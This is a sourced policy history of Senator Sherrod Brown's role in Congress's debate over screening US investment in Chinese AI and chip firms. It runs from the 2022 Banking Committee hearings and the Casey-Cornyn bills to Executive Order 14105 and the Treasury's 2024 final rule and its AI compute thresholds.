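# Sherrod Brown and US Restrictions on Investment in Chinese AI and Semiconductors

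## Why investment in China came before Brown's committee, 2018 to 2022

Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat, chaired the US Senate's Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs from 2021 until the start of 2025. In those years Congress and the Biden administration worked out whether the government should monitor or ban American investment in Chinese semiconductors, artificial intelligence and quantum technology. Outbound investment is money that American people or firms put into companies and projects abroad. No agency reviewed it deal by deal when Brown became chairman.

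The Senate's standing rules give Brown's committee, the Banking Committee, responsibility for export controls and defense production as well as banks and housing. The government's power to review foreign takeovers comes from the Defense Production Act. The committee therefore already oversaw two related kinds of restriction. Export controls are licensing rules, run mainly by the Commerce Department, on sending goods, software and technical knowledge abroad. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies led by the Treasury, reviews foreign investment coming into the country for security risks.

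### What the 2018 laws left out

In 2018, Congress overhauled both systems through two laws that Brown, then the committee's senior Democrat, worked on with its Republican chairman, Mike Crapo of Idaho. The Export Control Reform Act gave export controls a permanent basis in statute, and the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act, or FIRRMA, widened the range of deals CFIUS could review. In his floor speech *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2018), Brown said that under the old rules a Chinese investor who bought control of an American company faced a review, but one who took board seats or formed a joint venture could get the same technology without one.

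The first draft of FIRRMA would have let CFIUS review outbound investment, because some lawmakers feared that American firms were handing critical technology to Chinese partners in joint ventures. After a long debate, Congress limited CFIUS to inbound investment, apart from some joint ventures, and relied on stronger export controls to address the outbound risk. Sarah Bauerle Danzman, a scholar of investment policy at Indiana University, recounts this history in written testimony, *Bauerle Danzman testifies to the Senate Banking Committee on examining outbound investment* (2023).

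That compromise works if the danger in an investment is the technology transferred with it. Suppose the Commerce Department requires a license to send a chip-design program to China, and a Chinese start-up sets out to write its own version without American code. An American venture fund buys a stake, takes a board seat, advises the founders and introduces them to customers. Commerce has nothing to license because no controlled item has left the United States, and CFIUS has nothing to review because no foreign money has come in. Bauerle Danzman gave Brown's committee a shorter version of this example at a September 2022 hearing, published as the Senate Banking Committee's *Examining Outbound Investment* (2023).

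### The Casey-Cornyn bill

Bob Casey, Democrat of Pennsylvania, first proposed a law on outbound deals in 2020, when the pandemic had left the country short of protective equipment and computer chips. Casey and John Cornyn, Republican of Texas, introduced a new version in May 2021 as S. 1854, the U.S. Senate's *National Critical Capabilities Defense Act of 2021* (2021).

The National Critical Capabilities Defense Act was a broad supply-chain bill. It would have required American businesses to notify a new government panel before moving the design, production, ownership or other essential elements of a "national critical capability" to a country of concern, or to a company tied to one. Those capabilities included medical supplies, parts for critical infrastructure and components of weapons systems. Artificial intelligence and semiconductors appeared only in a list of eleven industries that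 the panel should study for possible addition later. The Alliance for American Manufacturing's *Cosponsor the National Critical Capabilities Defense Act* (2022), a lobbying letter, recommended the bill as a guard against offshoring in sectors such as agriculture, health and energy.

The US Trade Representative would have chaired the panel, which had twelve member agencies and 60 days to review a deal. The panel could only make recommendations. Only the president could suspend or prohibit a transaction, and only after finding credible evidence of an unacceptable risk and judging that no other law gave adequate authority to address the risk. The chair and ranking member (the senior member from the minority party) of any of several congressional committees, including Banking, could jointly force a review.

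Casey introduced S. 1854 with five cosponsors, and Brown was not among them. ProPublica's *S.1854* shows six cosponsors in all, so one more Democrat signed on later, but the tally does not identify that senator. At the 2022 hearing Brown thanked Casey and Cornyn for introducing the bill and put letters of support into the record, but he did not claim a role in it or call for its passage. On that evidence, he is better described as a sympathetic chairman than as a sponsor. His committee also did not control the bill. The Senate had referred it to the Finance Committee, presumably because it amended the Trade Act of 1974.

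Lawmakers considered including a version of the panel in the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories, but left it out. In a letter dated September 27, 2022, the sponsors then urged President Biden to act by executive order while Congress deliberated. The letter, released by Senator Casey's office (2022), was signed by Casey, Cornyn, Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi and four House members, but not by Brown.

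### The hearing of September 29, 2022

Two days later, Brown opened the hearing by saying that America's adversaries would use any means to close the technological gap, and that "what we do not know" was how far American investment was helping them.

The witnesses' figures support this. Casey cited $152 billion invested in Chinese state-owned enterprises and $54 billion in Chinese military companies as of 2020. Cornyn repeated an estimate, from a witness before the Intelligence Committee, that American investments in China had a market value of $2.3 trillion. Bauerle Danzman put American direct investment there, meaning lasting stakes that carry influence over management, at about $118 billion, or 1.8 percent of the worldwide total, plus roughly $60 billion in venture capital since 2010. These figures measure different things, so they need not contradict one another, but none of them shows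 what the Chinese companies were doing. Even a breakdown by sector would group a firm selling office software with an advanced chip laboratory. For that reason Bauerle Danzman favored starting with a notification requirement, which makes investors tell the government about a deal but does not by itself stop it.

Casey cited an estimate by the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labor movement, that trade with China had eliminated 3.7 million American jobs between 2001 and 2018. He also warned that venture capital was paying for technology China could turn against the United States. Cornyn asked for less, saying that trade and investment with China would continue and that Congress needed "the scalpel, not the sword," beginning with transparency. In his written statement, he insisted that an American company had financed AI software for the Chinese military, but he did not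 name the company.

The four expert witnesses were more cautious than the two senators:

- Bauerle Danzman saw a real gap and wanted a narrow remedy, confined to national security and to technologies where American firms lead and where practical know-how matters most. Too broad a rule, she warned, would push China toward self-sufficiency.
- Richard Ashooh, who had run export controls at the Commerce Department, preferred to amend existing powers. The export regulations had recently defined "support" by Americans to include financing, and Ashooh thought this might serve as a hook for limiting some investments.
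- Thomas Feddo, who had overseen CFIUS at the Treasury, thought Congress had not yet defined the problem. Lawmakers had held about six hearings before FIRRMA, and officials then needed two years to put it into effect, with a CFIUS staff already in place.
- Robert Strayer of the Information Technology Industry Council, which represents 80 technology companies, said that American firms pay for their next products out of worldwide sales. Strayer asked for precise rules, and for allies to adopt them too.

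By then, Ashooh worked for Lam Research, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment. He and Strayer both spoke for an industry with business in China to protect, which is a reason to be cautious about their preference for narrow rules. But Bauerle Danzman, who had no such stake, also preferred narrow rules.

Brown first asked Bauerle Danzman to explain the gaps in existing powers and their risks. His other questions were about notification, and none raised prohibition. Asked what information the government should collect, Ashooh said it should learn whether the investment involved anything under export restrictions. Feddo would have gone further and let the intelligence agencies and the FBI identify the riskiest sectors, since some cutting-edge technology is not yet under export controls.

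### Brown's two reasons

Brown shared the security argument with nearly everyone at the hearing. Brown's other argument was about offshoring, a long-standing concern. Brown told the hearing that technological leadership was "not the whole story." For thirty or forty years, Brown said, corporations had moved production in search of cheap labor, first to anti-union states and then overseas, and in some cases research jobs had followed the factories. Both letters that Brown entered in support of S. 1854 came from allies on this issue, one from the House sponsors Rosa DeLauro and Bill Pascrell and one from the AFL-CIO, the country's main federation of labor unions.

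Brown had held this view for more than two decades. In 2000, he voted in the House against granting China permanent normal trade relations, a status that ended the yearly renewal of its access to ordinary American tariff rates. He later tied that vote to the loss of over 276,000 manufacturing jobs in Ohio in a Senate Banking Committee statement, *Brown* (2023). The count begins with the North American Free Trade Agreement in 1994, so it cannot measure the effect of China alone.

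The loss of industrial jobs mostly does not support a rule limited to advanced technology. An investor who backs an AI start-up in Beijing does not close a plant in Ohio, and a rule about AI would not cover a manufacturer that moves an appliance plant to China. Bauerle Danzman also thought investment screening was a poor tool for bringing production home, because much of the supply chain had already left and forbidding a company to move does not make its American plant profitable. She recommended subsidies of the kind the CHIPS and Science Act provides.

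Brown connected the two arguments by saying that much innovation happens on the shop floor. In a written statement, Casey credited manufacturing with about 11 percent of the American economy and 70 percent of its research and development. If Brown is right, a country that loses factories eventually loses technology as well. But this argument supports a broad law like S. 1854, which covered production in many industries. A narrow rule has to be justified on security grounds, though chip plants are a partial exception, because a company that builds one in China may be forgoing one at home.

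In 2018 Brown told the Senate that CFIUS could consider only national security, and that a separate law should therefore have the Commerce Department judge large foreign investments by their effect on the economy and on workers. Brown had introduced that proposal in October 2017, and Chuck Grassley, Republican of Iowa, supported it, according to ProPublica's *S.1983*. The proposal covered only investment coming into the United States, and Brown did not offer a similar separation of security and economic review for investment going out.

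### Toomey's objections

Pat Toomey of Pennsylvania, the committee's ranking Republican, was "not reflexively opposed" to controls on investments that posed a credible security risk, but he doubted that anyone had shown the need for a new system. Alan Estevez, a Commerce Department official, had told the committee in July that the department could already block any transfer of technology, blueprints, procedural know-how or software to China, including as part of an investment. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had spoken of investments that "circumvent the spirit of export controls." Toomey replied that the spirit of the controls was hard to define and could easily be stretched.

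When Toomey asked for a specific transaction that existing law did not cover, Bauerle Danzman gave the hypothetical about design software. She said she knew of real cases but did not want to implicate particular companies. Ashooh thought the export rules already covered know-how, since they define technology largely as information. The only true gap he saw was that an entity barred from receiving American technology might still receive American money, although he had never seen a case of this while in office. Toomey had already observed that China has plenty of its own money.

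Bauerle Danzman had the stronger legal argument. A licensing rule for technical information does not cover a board member's advice on hiring, an introduction to a buyer, or the credibility that a young company gains from a well-known investor. Her evidence that such help matters came from research on foreign investment in general and from the record of venture capital in the United States. It did not show how often Americans had given such help to dangerous Chinese firms, and no one at the hearing named a specific case.

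Toomey also insisted that a statute come before any executive order. He argued that legislation is open and deliberative, while an order would probably not limit which technologies a president could add later. Feddo agreed, arguing that the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce and that a new bureaucracy is hard to undo. Bauerle Danzman disagreed, arguing that an order leaves room to experiment and that CFIUS itself began with one in 1975 and gained its statutory footing only gradually, from 1988. Cornyn had signed the letter urging Biden to act, but now called legislation "far preferable." Biden eventually acted before Congress did, issuing Executive Order 14105 in August 2023.

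A third worry was that the power would become a pretext for protectionism. Toomey pointed out that Donald Trump had nearly used emergency economic powers to put tariffs on Mexico over immigration, and had taxed imports from allies in the name of national security, a policy that Biden had continued. Toomey also said that a badly designed system would discourage founders from starting companies in the United States if doing so might shut them out of the Chinese market.

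Nobody on the panel disputed the danger of a loose mandate, and Bauerle Danzman and Cornyn both wanted the power limited to security. Minutes after Brown described factories leaving the Midwest, Cornyn said the government should not use outbound rules to settle old disputes over free trade or "labor versus big corporations." S. 1854 also gave Toomey some grounds for concern, because it directed the panel and the president to consider a deal's impact on domestic industry.

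In the Senate Banking Committee's *Toomey Warns Against Establishing a Flawed Outbound Investment Regime* (2022), Toomey proposed that investors should, at most, have to report direct investments in Chinese entities that make, develop or test a technology for which an American exporter would need a license. He did not propose a power to block such deals. Bauerle Danzman had proposed a similar starting point, but she noted that it would omit emerging technologies and suggested adding a short list of them after public comment. Strayer raised the opposite concern, that the Commerce list is very specific and that listing one application of AI should not bar investment in all AI. A limit based on export licenses therefore suits chipmaking tools far better than a general-purpose technology such as AI.

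Toomey hoped to work with Casey, Cornyn and Brown to write these principles into the annual defense bill. The South China Morning Post's *US Senate weighing limits on US investments in Chinese hi-tech businesses* reported that senators at the hearing hoped that year's bill would include at least some legislation on outbound investment. Congress passed the defense bill in December 2022 without any, and S. 1854 never advanced beyond Brown's hearing.

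## The 2023 hearings and the Senate vote

At the start of 2023, Tim Scott of South Carolina succeeded Toomey as the Banking Committee's ranking Republican, and Brown remained chairman. Outbound investment came up at two of the committee's hearings before the Senate voted on it in July. Brown did not pursue the subject at the first hearing, but at the second he mentioned a new Casey-Cornyn proposal and asked the Treasury what risk such a law would address.

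### The February hearing

The Senate Banking Committee's hearing on February 28 covered sanctions, export controls and investment screening. It took place four days after the first anniversary of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and most of the transcript, *Advancing National Security and Foreign Policy Through Sanctions, Export Controls* (2024), is about Russia. Three former officials testified: Daleep Singh, who helped design the Russia sanctions at the White House; Clay Lowery, who oversaw CFIUS at the Treasury; and Kevin Wolf, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department.

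Brown said that China aimed to dominate advanced technology, and that its policy of merging civilian and military industry erased the line between commercial and military products. He also said he had worked with both parties to keep American "technology or financing" from harming national security. He did not mention AI or semiconductors by name, and his questions were about sanctions and export controls. When he asked what lessons from the response to Russia applied to China, Singh replied that China had nearly caught up with the United States in AI, biotechnology and even quantum technology.

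Lowery discussed outbound screening at the committee's request. He advised Congress and the administration to avoid vague terms, not to duplicate existing powers, and to remember that reviews require staff. He said controls on deals unrelated to security would probably hurt American competitiveness and might weaken security. Feddo, another former CFIUS official, had given the committee much the same advice five months earlier. Brown did not ask Lowery about outbound screening.

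Wolf thought the recent American controls on chip exports had been very effective, but he wanted allies to adopt the same rules, since their companies make similar products. Limits on investment have the same weakness, because a European or Asian fund can replace an American one.

### The May hearing

Two serving officials from the Treasury and two from Commerce testified at the May 31 hearing, which was about China. FedFin (2023), a Washington policy-analysis firm, wrote that the hearing focused largely on fentanyl and that the committee's Democrats tried to find out what the administration planned to do about outbound investment.

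In his prepared opening statement, released by the Senate Banking Committee, Brown said that Casey and Cornyn were "working on legislation that would address a gap in our existing national security authorities." The gap concerned the risks posed by certain American investments abroad. Brown wanted the witnesses' views on this proposal and three other bipartisan ideas, which concerned Chinese purchases of farmland, exports of personal data, and communications technology.

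Brown thus accepted that a gap existed, which Toomey had disputed the year before. He did not promise a committee vote or say whether a law should include a power to block deals. Axios' *Lawmakers look at US investments clampdown* (2023) reported that the committee would "consider" the forthcoming measure, which is slightly stronger than Brown's own wording. Axios also said Brown had backed S. 1854, the earlier and broader bill, but did not say how.

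Brown mentioned semiconductors once, as a technology that recent laws were helping to fund at home, and did not mention AI. Paul Rosen, the assistant Treasury secretary for investment security, linked the investment question to AI. *Statement of Paul Rosen* (Rosen, 2023) has one paragraph on outbound investment, in which he said that agencies were still discussing how to restrict certain investments in sensitive technologies.

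Rosen gave more detail in response to questions, according to SIFMA's *Countering China* (2023), a summary by the securities industry's trade association. When Brown asked what gap an outbound program would fill, Rosen said the administration was considering a targeted program for technologies that China could use against the United States in military or intelligence work. Bob Menendez, Democrat of New Jersey, asked whether a rule could be broad enough to be effective but still narrow enough to administer. Rosen replied that officials were working on a narrow program to restrict American investment that came with expertise, in fields such as advanced semiconductors, AI and quantum computing.

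According to Axios, Rosen also said the government lacked "an effective tool to target the money and sophistication, with the know-how" going into these technologies. Bauerle Danzman had made the same argument in 2022. Axios wrongly treated the executive order as already issued, but Biden signed it ten weeks later.

John Fetterman, Democrat of Pennsylvania, asked how transparency about investments could help. Rosen answered that the administration aimed to target investment in technologies that could affect national security. The Treasury was therefore already planning restrictions, while the Senate sponsors were moving toward a law that would only collect information.

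### How much American money was in Chinese AI

The most detailed public count of American investment came from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in February 2023. Its researchers, Ngor Luong and Emily Weinstein, searched Crunchbase, a commercial database of company funding, for investments in Chinese AI companies from 2015 to 2021. According to Fox Business' *US weighs restrictions on investment in Chinese AI firms*, they found that 167 American investors took part in 401 of the 2,299 investments in the data, about 17 percent. Those deals brought 251 companies $40.2 billion of the $110 billion that Chinese AI companies raised in all.

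The $40.2 billion is the full value of every deal that included at least one American investor. If an American fund put $5 million into a $100 million round, the total included all $100 million. The researchers could not tell how much of the money was American. They could also count only deals that appeared in Crunchbase, and the totals do not show which companies worked for the Chinese military.

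The study's other findings give both sides some support. Chinese investors dominated the market, which suggests that many companies could have found money without Americans. But 91 percent of the American deals came at venture-capital stages, when an investor's guidance can matter as well as the money. Luong and Weinstein concluded that the government could not yet monitor these flows well. They recommended collecting data through a pilot program and being cautious about going further.

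On the Senate floor in July, Casey cited testimony to the Intelligence Committee that American companies' capital investment in China in 2020 had exceeded $200 billion in AI alone. That is nearly twice what Chinese AI companies raised from all investors in seven years, according to the Georgetown study, and well above the $118 billion that Bauerle Danzman gave for all American direct investment in China. Casey may have been citing a broader measure, such as the market value of shares in large technology companies, but he did not explain the figure, and it is not a reliable measure of how much money Americans put into Chinese AI in one year.

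### What the amendment required

Cornyn and Casey offered their new proposal, the Outbound Investment Transparency Act, as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill. Two days after the Senate adopted it, they introduced the measure as a separate bill, S. 2678, the U.S. Senate's *Outbound Investment Transparency Act of 2023* (2023). An American investor would have had to work through four questions:

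1. Is the technology covered? The list had six fields: advanced semiconductors and microelectronics, AI, quantum technology, hypersonics, satellite communications, and networked laser scanners with both civilian and military uses. The Treasury would define the sectors within each field.
2. Is the foreign company covered? The countries of concern were China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A company counted if it was based or incorporated in one of them, if its shares traded mainly there, or if such companies owned more than half of it. A company could escape the rule by showing that Americans, or nationals of countries the Treasury approved, ultimately owned most of it.
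3. Is the deal covered? Buying shares counted, and so did making loans that carried an owner's rights, setting up a subsidiary, forming a joint venture or research partnership, and taking a board seat, even as an observer. The Treasury could exempt small deals, ordinary business dealings and categories it judged to be in the national interest.
4. When is the notice due? Normally, the investor had to notify the Treasury at least 14 days before completing the deal. For a "secured transaction," which the text did not define, the deadline was 14 days afterward.

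In Bauerle Danzman's example of an American venture fund backing a Chinese chip-design start-up, the fund would have had to report the deal. The Treasury could check that the notice was complete, share the information with other agencies and allied governments, and include the deal in a yearly report to Congress, but it could not delay or stop the investment.

The bill would also have made it unlawful to fail to file a notice, or to misstate or omit an important fact, but it set no fine. Instead, the president could direct the attorney general to seek "appropriate relief" in federal court. The Treasury would have had 360 days to write the rules, and the duty to notify would have begun 90 days after they took effect, so the first notices might not have arrived until about fifteen months after the law passed.

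The sponsors had given up a good deal since 2021:

| | S. 1854 (2021) | Casey-Cornyn amendment (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Critical supply chains, including medical goods; AI and chips only as subjects for study | Six technology fields, including AI and advanced chips |
| Who runs it | A twelve-agency panel under the US Trade Representative | The Treasury, coordinating with Commerce |
| Government's response | A review of up to 60 days | A check that the notice is complete |
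| Power to stop a deal | The president, on the panel's recommendation | None |

*Insight into the Senate's Outbound Investment Mechanism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, credits the Biden administration with encouraging Casey and Cornyn to scale the bill back. CSIS also concluded that the Treasury could not add new sectors or countries, which would have partly addressed Toomey's concern that the power would keep growing. It still expected a chilling effect on investors. The Semiconductor Industry Association warned that broad, unilateral US limits on chip sales would weaken American companies and provoke China.

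The new text did little to address Brown's argument about lost factories, since it covered new plants in China only in the six fields. But the Treasury's yearly report was supposed to recommend ways to support American production in those fields.

### The vote of July 25, 2023

The Senate adopted the amendment by 91 votes to 6, well above the 60 it needed. Before the vote, Casey stressed that the amendment would only require companies to notify the Treasury. Cornyn said that the sponsors were "not asking for any sort of limitation on investments" in China, and that what to do with the information should be debated later. The debate appears in the Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024* (2023).

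Five Republicans voted no: Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, Mike Braun of Indiana, Mike Lee of Utah, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Thom Tillis of North Carolina. Kyrsten Sinema of Arizona, an independent who had left the Democratic Party, joined them. Tillis and Sinema sat on Brown's committee. None of the six spoke against the amendment before the vote, so the debate does not show their reasons. Schumer had acknowledged concerns in both parties about the text and promised to work on them in the negotiations with the House.

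Brown voted yes but did not speak on the amendment. His only speech before the vote was a tribute to Amy Kaplan, a retiring official of the Jewish Federation of Cleveland. The Record lists Cornyn as offering the amendment "for himself and others" without naming the others, so it does not show whether Brown was a cosponsor. Brown did cosponsor the amendment the Senate adopted next, on foreign purchases of farmland; its sponsor, Mike Rounds of South Dakota, thanked him by name.

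Scott did not vote on either amendment. The roll call lists him as absent.

### Brown and Scott

Senator Tim Scott's office nonetheless said in *Scott Secures Wins in Defense Bill* that he had been "instrumental in the crafting" of the outbound amendment. This is plausible. Scott was the senior Republican on the Banking Committee, which had authority over the Defense Production Act, the law the amendment would have changed, and Casey told the Senate that the committee had vetted the proposal. But Scott's office did not say which provisions he had changed, and neither Casey nor Cornyn mentioned him in their speeches.

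The same press release gives reason to be cautious about claims of credit. It described the FEND Off Fentanyl Act, which would sanction fentanyl traffickers and their Chinese suppliers, as Scott's legislation and did not mention Brown. Yet Brown had said at the May hearing that he and Scott introduced the bill with a majority of the committee. The bill drew 66 Senate cosponsors, passed the committee unanimously and was added to the Senate's defense bill.

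Brown and Scott jointly produced a fentanyl bill, but there is no comparable public record of them working together on investment. Scott was not a sponsor of S. 2678, whose only original cosponsor was Casey. According to SIFMA's summary of the May hearing, four Democrats asked about outbound investment, while Scott asked about fentanyl and mobile apps and recommended using existing tools against China. The two senators' staffs may have negotiated over the amendment in private.

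Brown's committee never voted on the outbound proposal. The Senate referred S. 2678 to the committee on July 27, after the amendment had passed, and the bill went no further. The committee held two markups (sessions in which members amend and vote on bills) in 2023, according to Scott's report in the Senate Banking Committee's *Year in Review* (2023). They were its first since 2019. One approved the fentanyl bill, and the other took up banking for state-licensed cannabis businesses. Brown had held a hearing on the outbound proposal and voted for it on the Senate floor, but he had not held a markup on it, which is a chairman's most direct means of shaping a bill.

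### Why the House left it out

The House and Senate had passed different defense bills, and the compromise version that Congress passed in December 2023 did not contain the outbound amendment. In a January 2024 statement from the Senate Banking Committee, Brown said the House had "blocked" the amendment, along with the farmland amendment and the fentanyl bill. He credited the outbound amendment to Casey and Cornyn and called all three measures top priorities of the committee.

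Brown did not name anyone, but the most likely obstacle was Patrick McHenry of North Carolina, the Republican chairman of the House Financial Services Committee. Negotiators on the defense bill usually want the consent of the committees whose laws a provision would change, and McHenry's committee oversaw both CFIUS and the Defense Production Act. Willems (2023), a former White House trade official, had told the committee in February that it would play "a pivotal role" on restricting capital flows to China. All three measures Brown listed involved the Treasury's powers over investment or sanctions, so a wider dispute between the chambers may also have contributed.

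McHenry objected partly on practical grounds. In a May 2023 letter to the Treasury, quoted by Axios, he said the planned executive order would "prove futile in its intended effect" and would reduce the influence of Western firms in Chinese markets. If Americans leave, Chinese investors can replace them, and the US government loses what those Americans might have learned or influenced. McHenry preferred sanctions on named Chinese companies to rules for whole sectors. With a list, an investor knows which companies are off limits, and the government has to justify each name. Strayer had raised a similar concern in 2022 about rules broad enough to cover all AI.

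Some House Republicans disagreed with him. Mike Gallagher, who chaired the select committee on China, wanted investment restrictions in the defense bill. Michael McCaul, chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee, also argued for restrictions on November 30, 2023, in remarks cited in testimony from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2024).

Supporters answered that the government did not yet know enough to choose its targets. Casey wanted notices so that officials could see how much critical technology was reaching China through American investment, and Cornyn told the Senate that policymakers first had to "know the facts." The Georgetown figures strengthen that answer because most of the American deals involved young companies, which officials are unlikely to have investigated or put on a sanctions list. McHenry's warning about futility also applies much better to a ban than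 to the amendment, which would have let every deal go ahead.

The two approaches could have worked together, since notices could have helped the Treasury decide which companies to sanction. Luong and Weinstein had recommended both collecting data and expanding an existing Treasury list of Chinese military-linked companies. Congress left both the notification requirement and a new sanctions list out of the 2023 defense bill, so the only new rules on outbound investment that year came from Biden's executive order.

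## The Treasury program and Brown's oversight of it, August 2023 to January 2025

On August 9, 2023, fifteen days after the Senate vote, Biden signed Executive Order 14105. Unlike the Casey-Cornyn amendment, the order required the Treasury to ban some deals. Brown held two hearings that touched on outbound investment while the Treasury was writing the rules. The rules took effect the day before his Senate term ended.

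### What Biden ordered

In *Addressing United States Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products*, Biden (2023) declared a national emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets a president restrict dealings with foreign countries after declaring such an emergency over a threat from abroad. The threat was the progress of certain countries in technologies that serve their armed forces, spying, surveillance and cyber operations. Biden found that some American investments made the threat worse because investors bring help and contacts as well as money, the same reason Bauerle Danzman had given in 2022.

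The order covers semiconductors and microelectronics, quantum information technologies, and artificial intelligence. It required the Treasury to define two classes of transaction in these sectors: notifiable transactions, which investors must report because they "may contribute" to the threat, and prohibited transactions, which investors may not make because they pose a "particularly acute" threat. An annex named China, including Hong Kong and Macau, as the only country of concern.

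The Casey-Cornyn amendment had covered more technologies and countries than the order. The order left out Russia, Iran and North Korea, which probably made little difference because sanctions already barred most American investment there. It also left out hypersonics and satellite communications, a more substantial loss.

Some members of Congress wanted the order to go further. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul on Executive Order Curbing US Tech Investment in China* (2023), McCaul, the committee's chairman, welcomed the limits on new investments but objected that the order left out existing ones, as well as biotechnology and energy. A web search turned up no statement by Brown on the order or on the Treasury's final rule fourteen months later, though his office may have commented to reporters.

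### Brown's two hearings in 2024

Brown discussed outbound investment again on January 18, 2024, at a hearing on competition with China in emerging technology. In his prepared statement, released by the Senate Banking Committee, he said the Casey-Cornyn amendment would help the government monitor American investments that fund critical technology in China, and he promised to work to make it law. He did not mention Biden's order, issued five months earlier.

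Brown gave more attention to export controls. Citing Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, he said the bureau that runs them had roughly the same budget as ten years earlier, despite a growing workload. He wanted stronger powers, more money and better analysis of how US restrictions affected China and American companies.

Scott used the January hearing to criticize the Commerce Department's limits on gun exports, according to his *2024 Year-End & Oversight Report for the 118th Congress* (Scott, 2024). The report's table of contents has headings for fentanyl, Iran and Chinese influence at universities, but none for outbound investment. The Treasury program was evidently not one of the achievements Scott most wanted to publicize, though this does not show that he opposed it.

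The second hearing, on July 25, 2024, covered export controls, investment screening and the Defense Production Act. By then the Treasury had published a proposed rule. According to remarks released by the Senate Banking Committee, Brown told the hearing that the administration was setting up a program to "better understand – and stop – U.S. investments that build up China's military." His earlier statements on outbound investment had been about gaps in the law and monitoring, but here he spoke favorably of a program that would also block deals.

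It is less clear how much credit Brown was claiming. He then said that he and many others in both parties had been pressing for "this kind of action," but he may have meant only a separate proposal on foreign purchases of land near military bases. He made the remark directly after describing that proposal and just before mentioning the worries of Ohio farmers.

Brown also repeated his older argument about factories, saying "you can't separate the economy and our national security." But an investment that eliminates Ohio jobs falls under the Treasury program only if it involves one of the listed technologies.

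Rosen, the Treasury official who had testified in May 2023, reported that the Treasury had received 60 comments on its first outline and would now review comments on the proposed rule. In *Advancing National Security through Export Controls, Investment Security, and the Defense Production*, Rosen (2024) asked Congress for $16.7 million for the program in fiscal year 2025 and said its success would depend on resources. He also said the Treasury was encouraging allies to adopt similar measures. Brown's committee could support the budget request, but the appropriations committees controlled the money.

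### Whom the final rule binds

The Treasury Department announced its final rule, *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), on October 28, 2024, and it took effect on January 2, 2025. The rule applies to American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organized in the United States, and anyone physically in the country. An American company must also take "all reasonable steps" to keep a foreign company it controls from making a prohibited deal. An American executive at a foreign fund may not approve such a deal, but may step aside and let colleagues decide.

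The rule covers purchases of shares, loans that carry an owner's rights, joint ventures, new facilities in China and some stakes in foreign funds. The target company must generally be Chinese, or at least half Chinese-owned, and must work on a listed technology. A company elsewhere can also count if it holds a stake in such businesses and they account for more than half of its revenue, profit or spending.

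Investors have to find out whether a deal qualifies. The Treasury expects them to question the company, seek contractual assurances and check public records. An investor who avoids asking may still be liable, because the rule applies to anyone who knew the facts or had reason to know them.

The main exceptions are:

- shares that trade publicly, and shares in registered funds such as index funds;
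- a passive stake of up to $2 million in an investment fund, or a larger one if the fund promises not to use the investor's money for covered deals;
- a purchase that buys out all the Chinese owners, if the company is no longer covered afterward;
- money that an investor had already committed before January 2, 2025.

The first two exceptions do not apply if the investor gets more than a minority shareholder's standard protections. The Treasury can also exempt a deal in the national interest.

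The exception for public shares is the most contentious. During the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on U.S. Efforts to Address* investments in China, a reporter asked whether Americans could still buy traded shares in Chinese defense companies. An official replied that the Treasury already had separate sanctions for such purchases. Those sanctions apply only to companies on a list, so a company not on the list can still raise money from American shareholders. The exception still fits the order's reasoning, because someone who buys a few shares on an exchange does not advise the founders or introduce them to customers.

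On the same call, an official said the administration had studied cases in which venture investors backed Chinese cybersecurity firms that the Commerce Department later blacklisted for working with China's military or intelligence services. Toomey had asked for specific cases in 2022 and received only a hypothetical. The official did not name the firms either, but gave more concrete evidence than Brown's witnesses had.

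An investor who breaks the rule faces a civil fine of up to $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater. A willful violation carries a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. The Treasury can also force the investor to undo a prohibited deal.

### The tests for chips, quantum technology and AI

| Technology | Prohibited | Notice only |
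|---|---|---|
| Chips | Chip-design software, major chipmaking equipment, advanced chips and packaging, and very powerful supercomputers | Designing, making or packaging any other chip |
| Quantum | Quantum computers and their critical parts; certain sensors and communication networks | None |
| AI | Systems for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use; other systems above the higher computing thresholds | Systems above a lower computing threshold, or for certain uses such as cybersecurity and robot control |

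For the processors that do a computer's calculations, the prohibition covers advanced manufacturing, defined as the 16/14-nanometer generation and beyond. Smaller numbers mean more advanced chips. Memory chips have their own limits. For chip design, the Treasury borrowed a performance limit from the export controls.

An American company that builds a chip plant in China has to report it, even if the plant makes only older types of chips, and may not build an advanced plant unless an exception applies. These rules are the part of the program closest to Brown's concern about factories moving abroad.

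The AI thresholds are based on the total number of computational operations, arithmetic steps such as adding or multiplying two numbers, used to train a system. An investment requires notice if the Chinese company develops a system trained with more than 10²³ operations. The rule prohibits the investment if the system is trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, whatever the system is for, or more than 10²⁴ if the training data consist mainly of biological sequences, such as DNA.

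A machine performing 100 quadrillion operations a second would take about twelve days to perform 10²³ operations and a little over three years to perform 10²⁵. Developers shorten that time by using more or faster machines, but this doesn't change the total number of operations.

Training computation is only a rough measure of danger. A small model can help choose military targets, so the military and surveillance prohibitions apply to models of any size. Blocking harmless investments is harder to avoid, because the 10²⁵ limit also covers a large model used only to write advertisements. One commenter asked for licenses when a company could show that its system would not go to military or surveillance users. The Treasury refused, saying that case-by-case review would take too much time and money and would probably yield few approvals. The Treasury must periodically reconsider whether the thresholds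 still work.

The Treasury also rejected a request to replace its technology tests with a new list of companies, an approach close to the one McHenry favored. It said such a list would quickly go out of date and companies could restructure to escape it. But the rule does use existing blacklists. If a Chinese company is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, for example, the rule prohibits deals with it that would otherwise require only notice.

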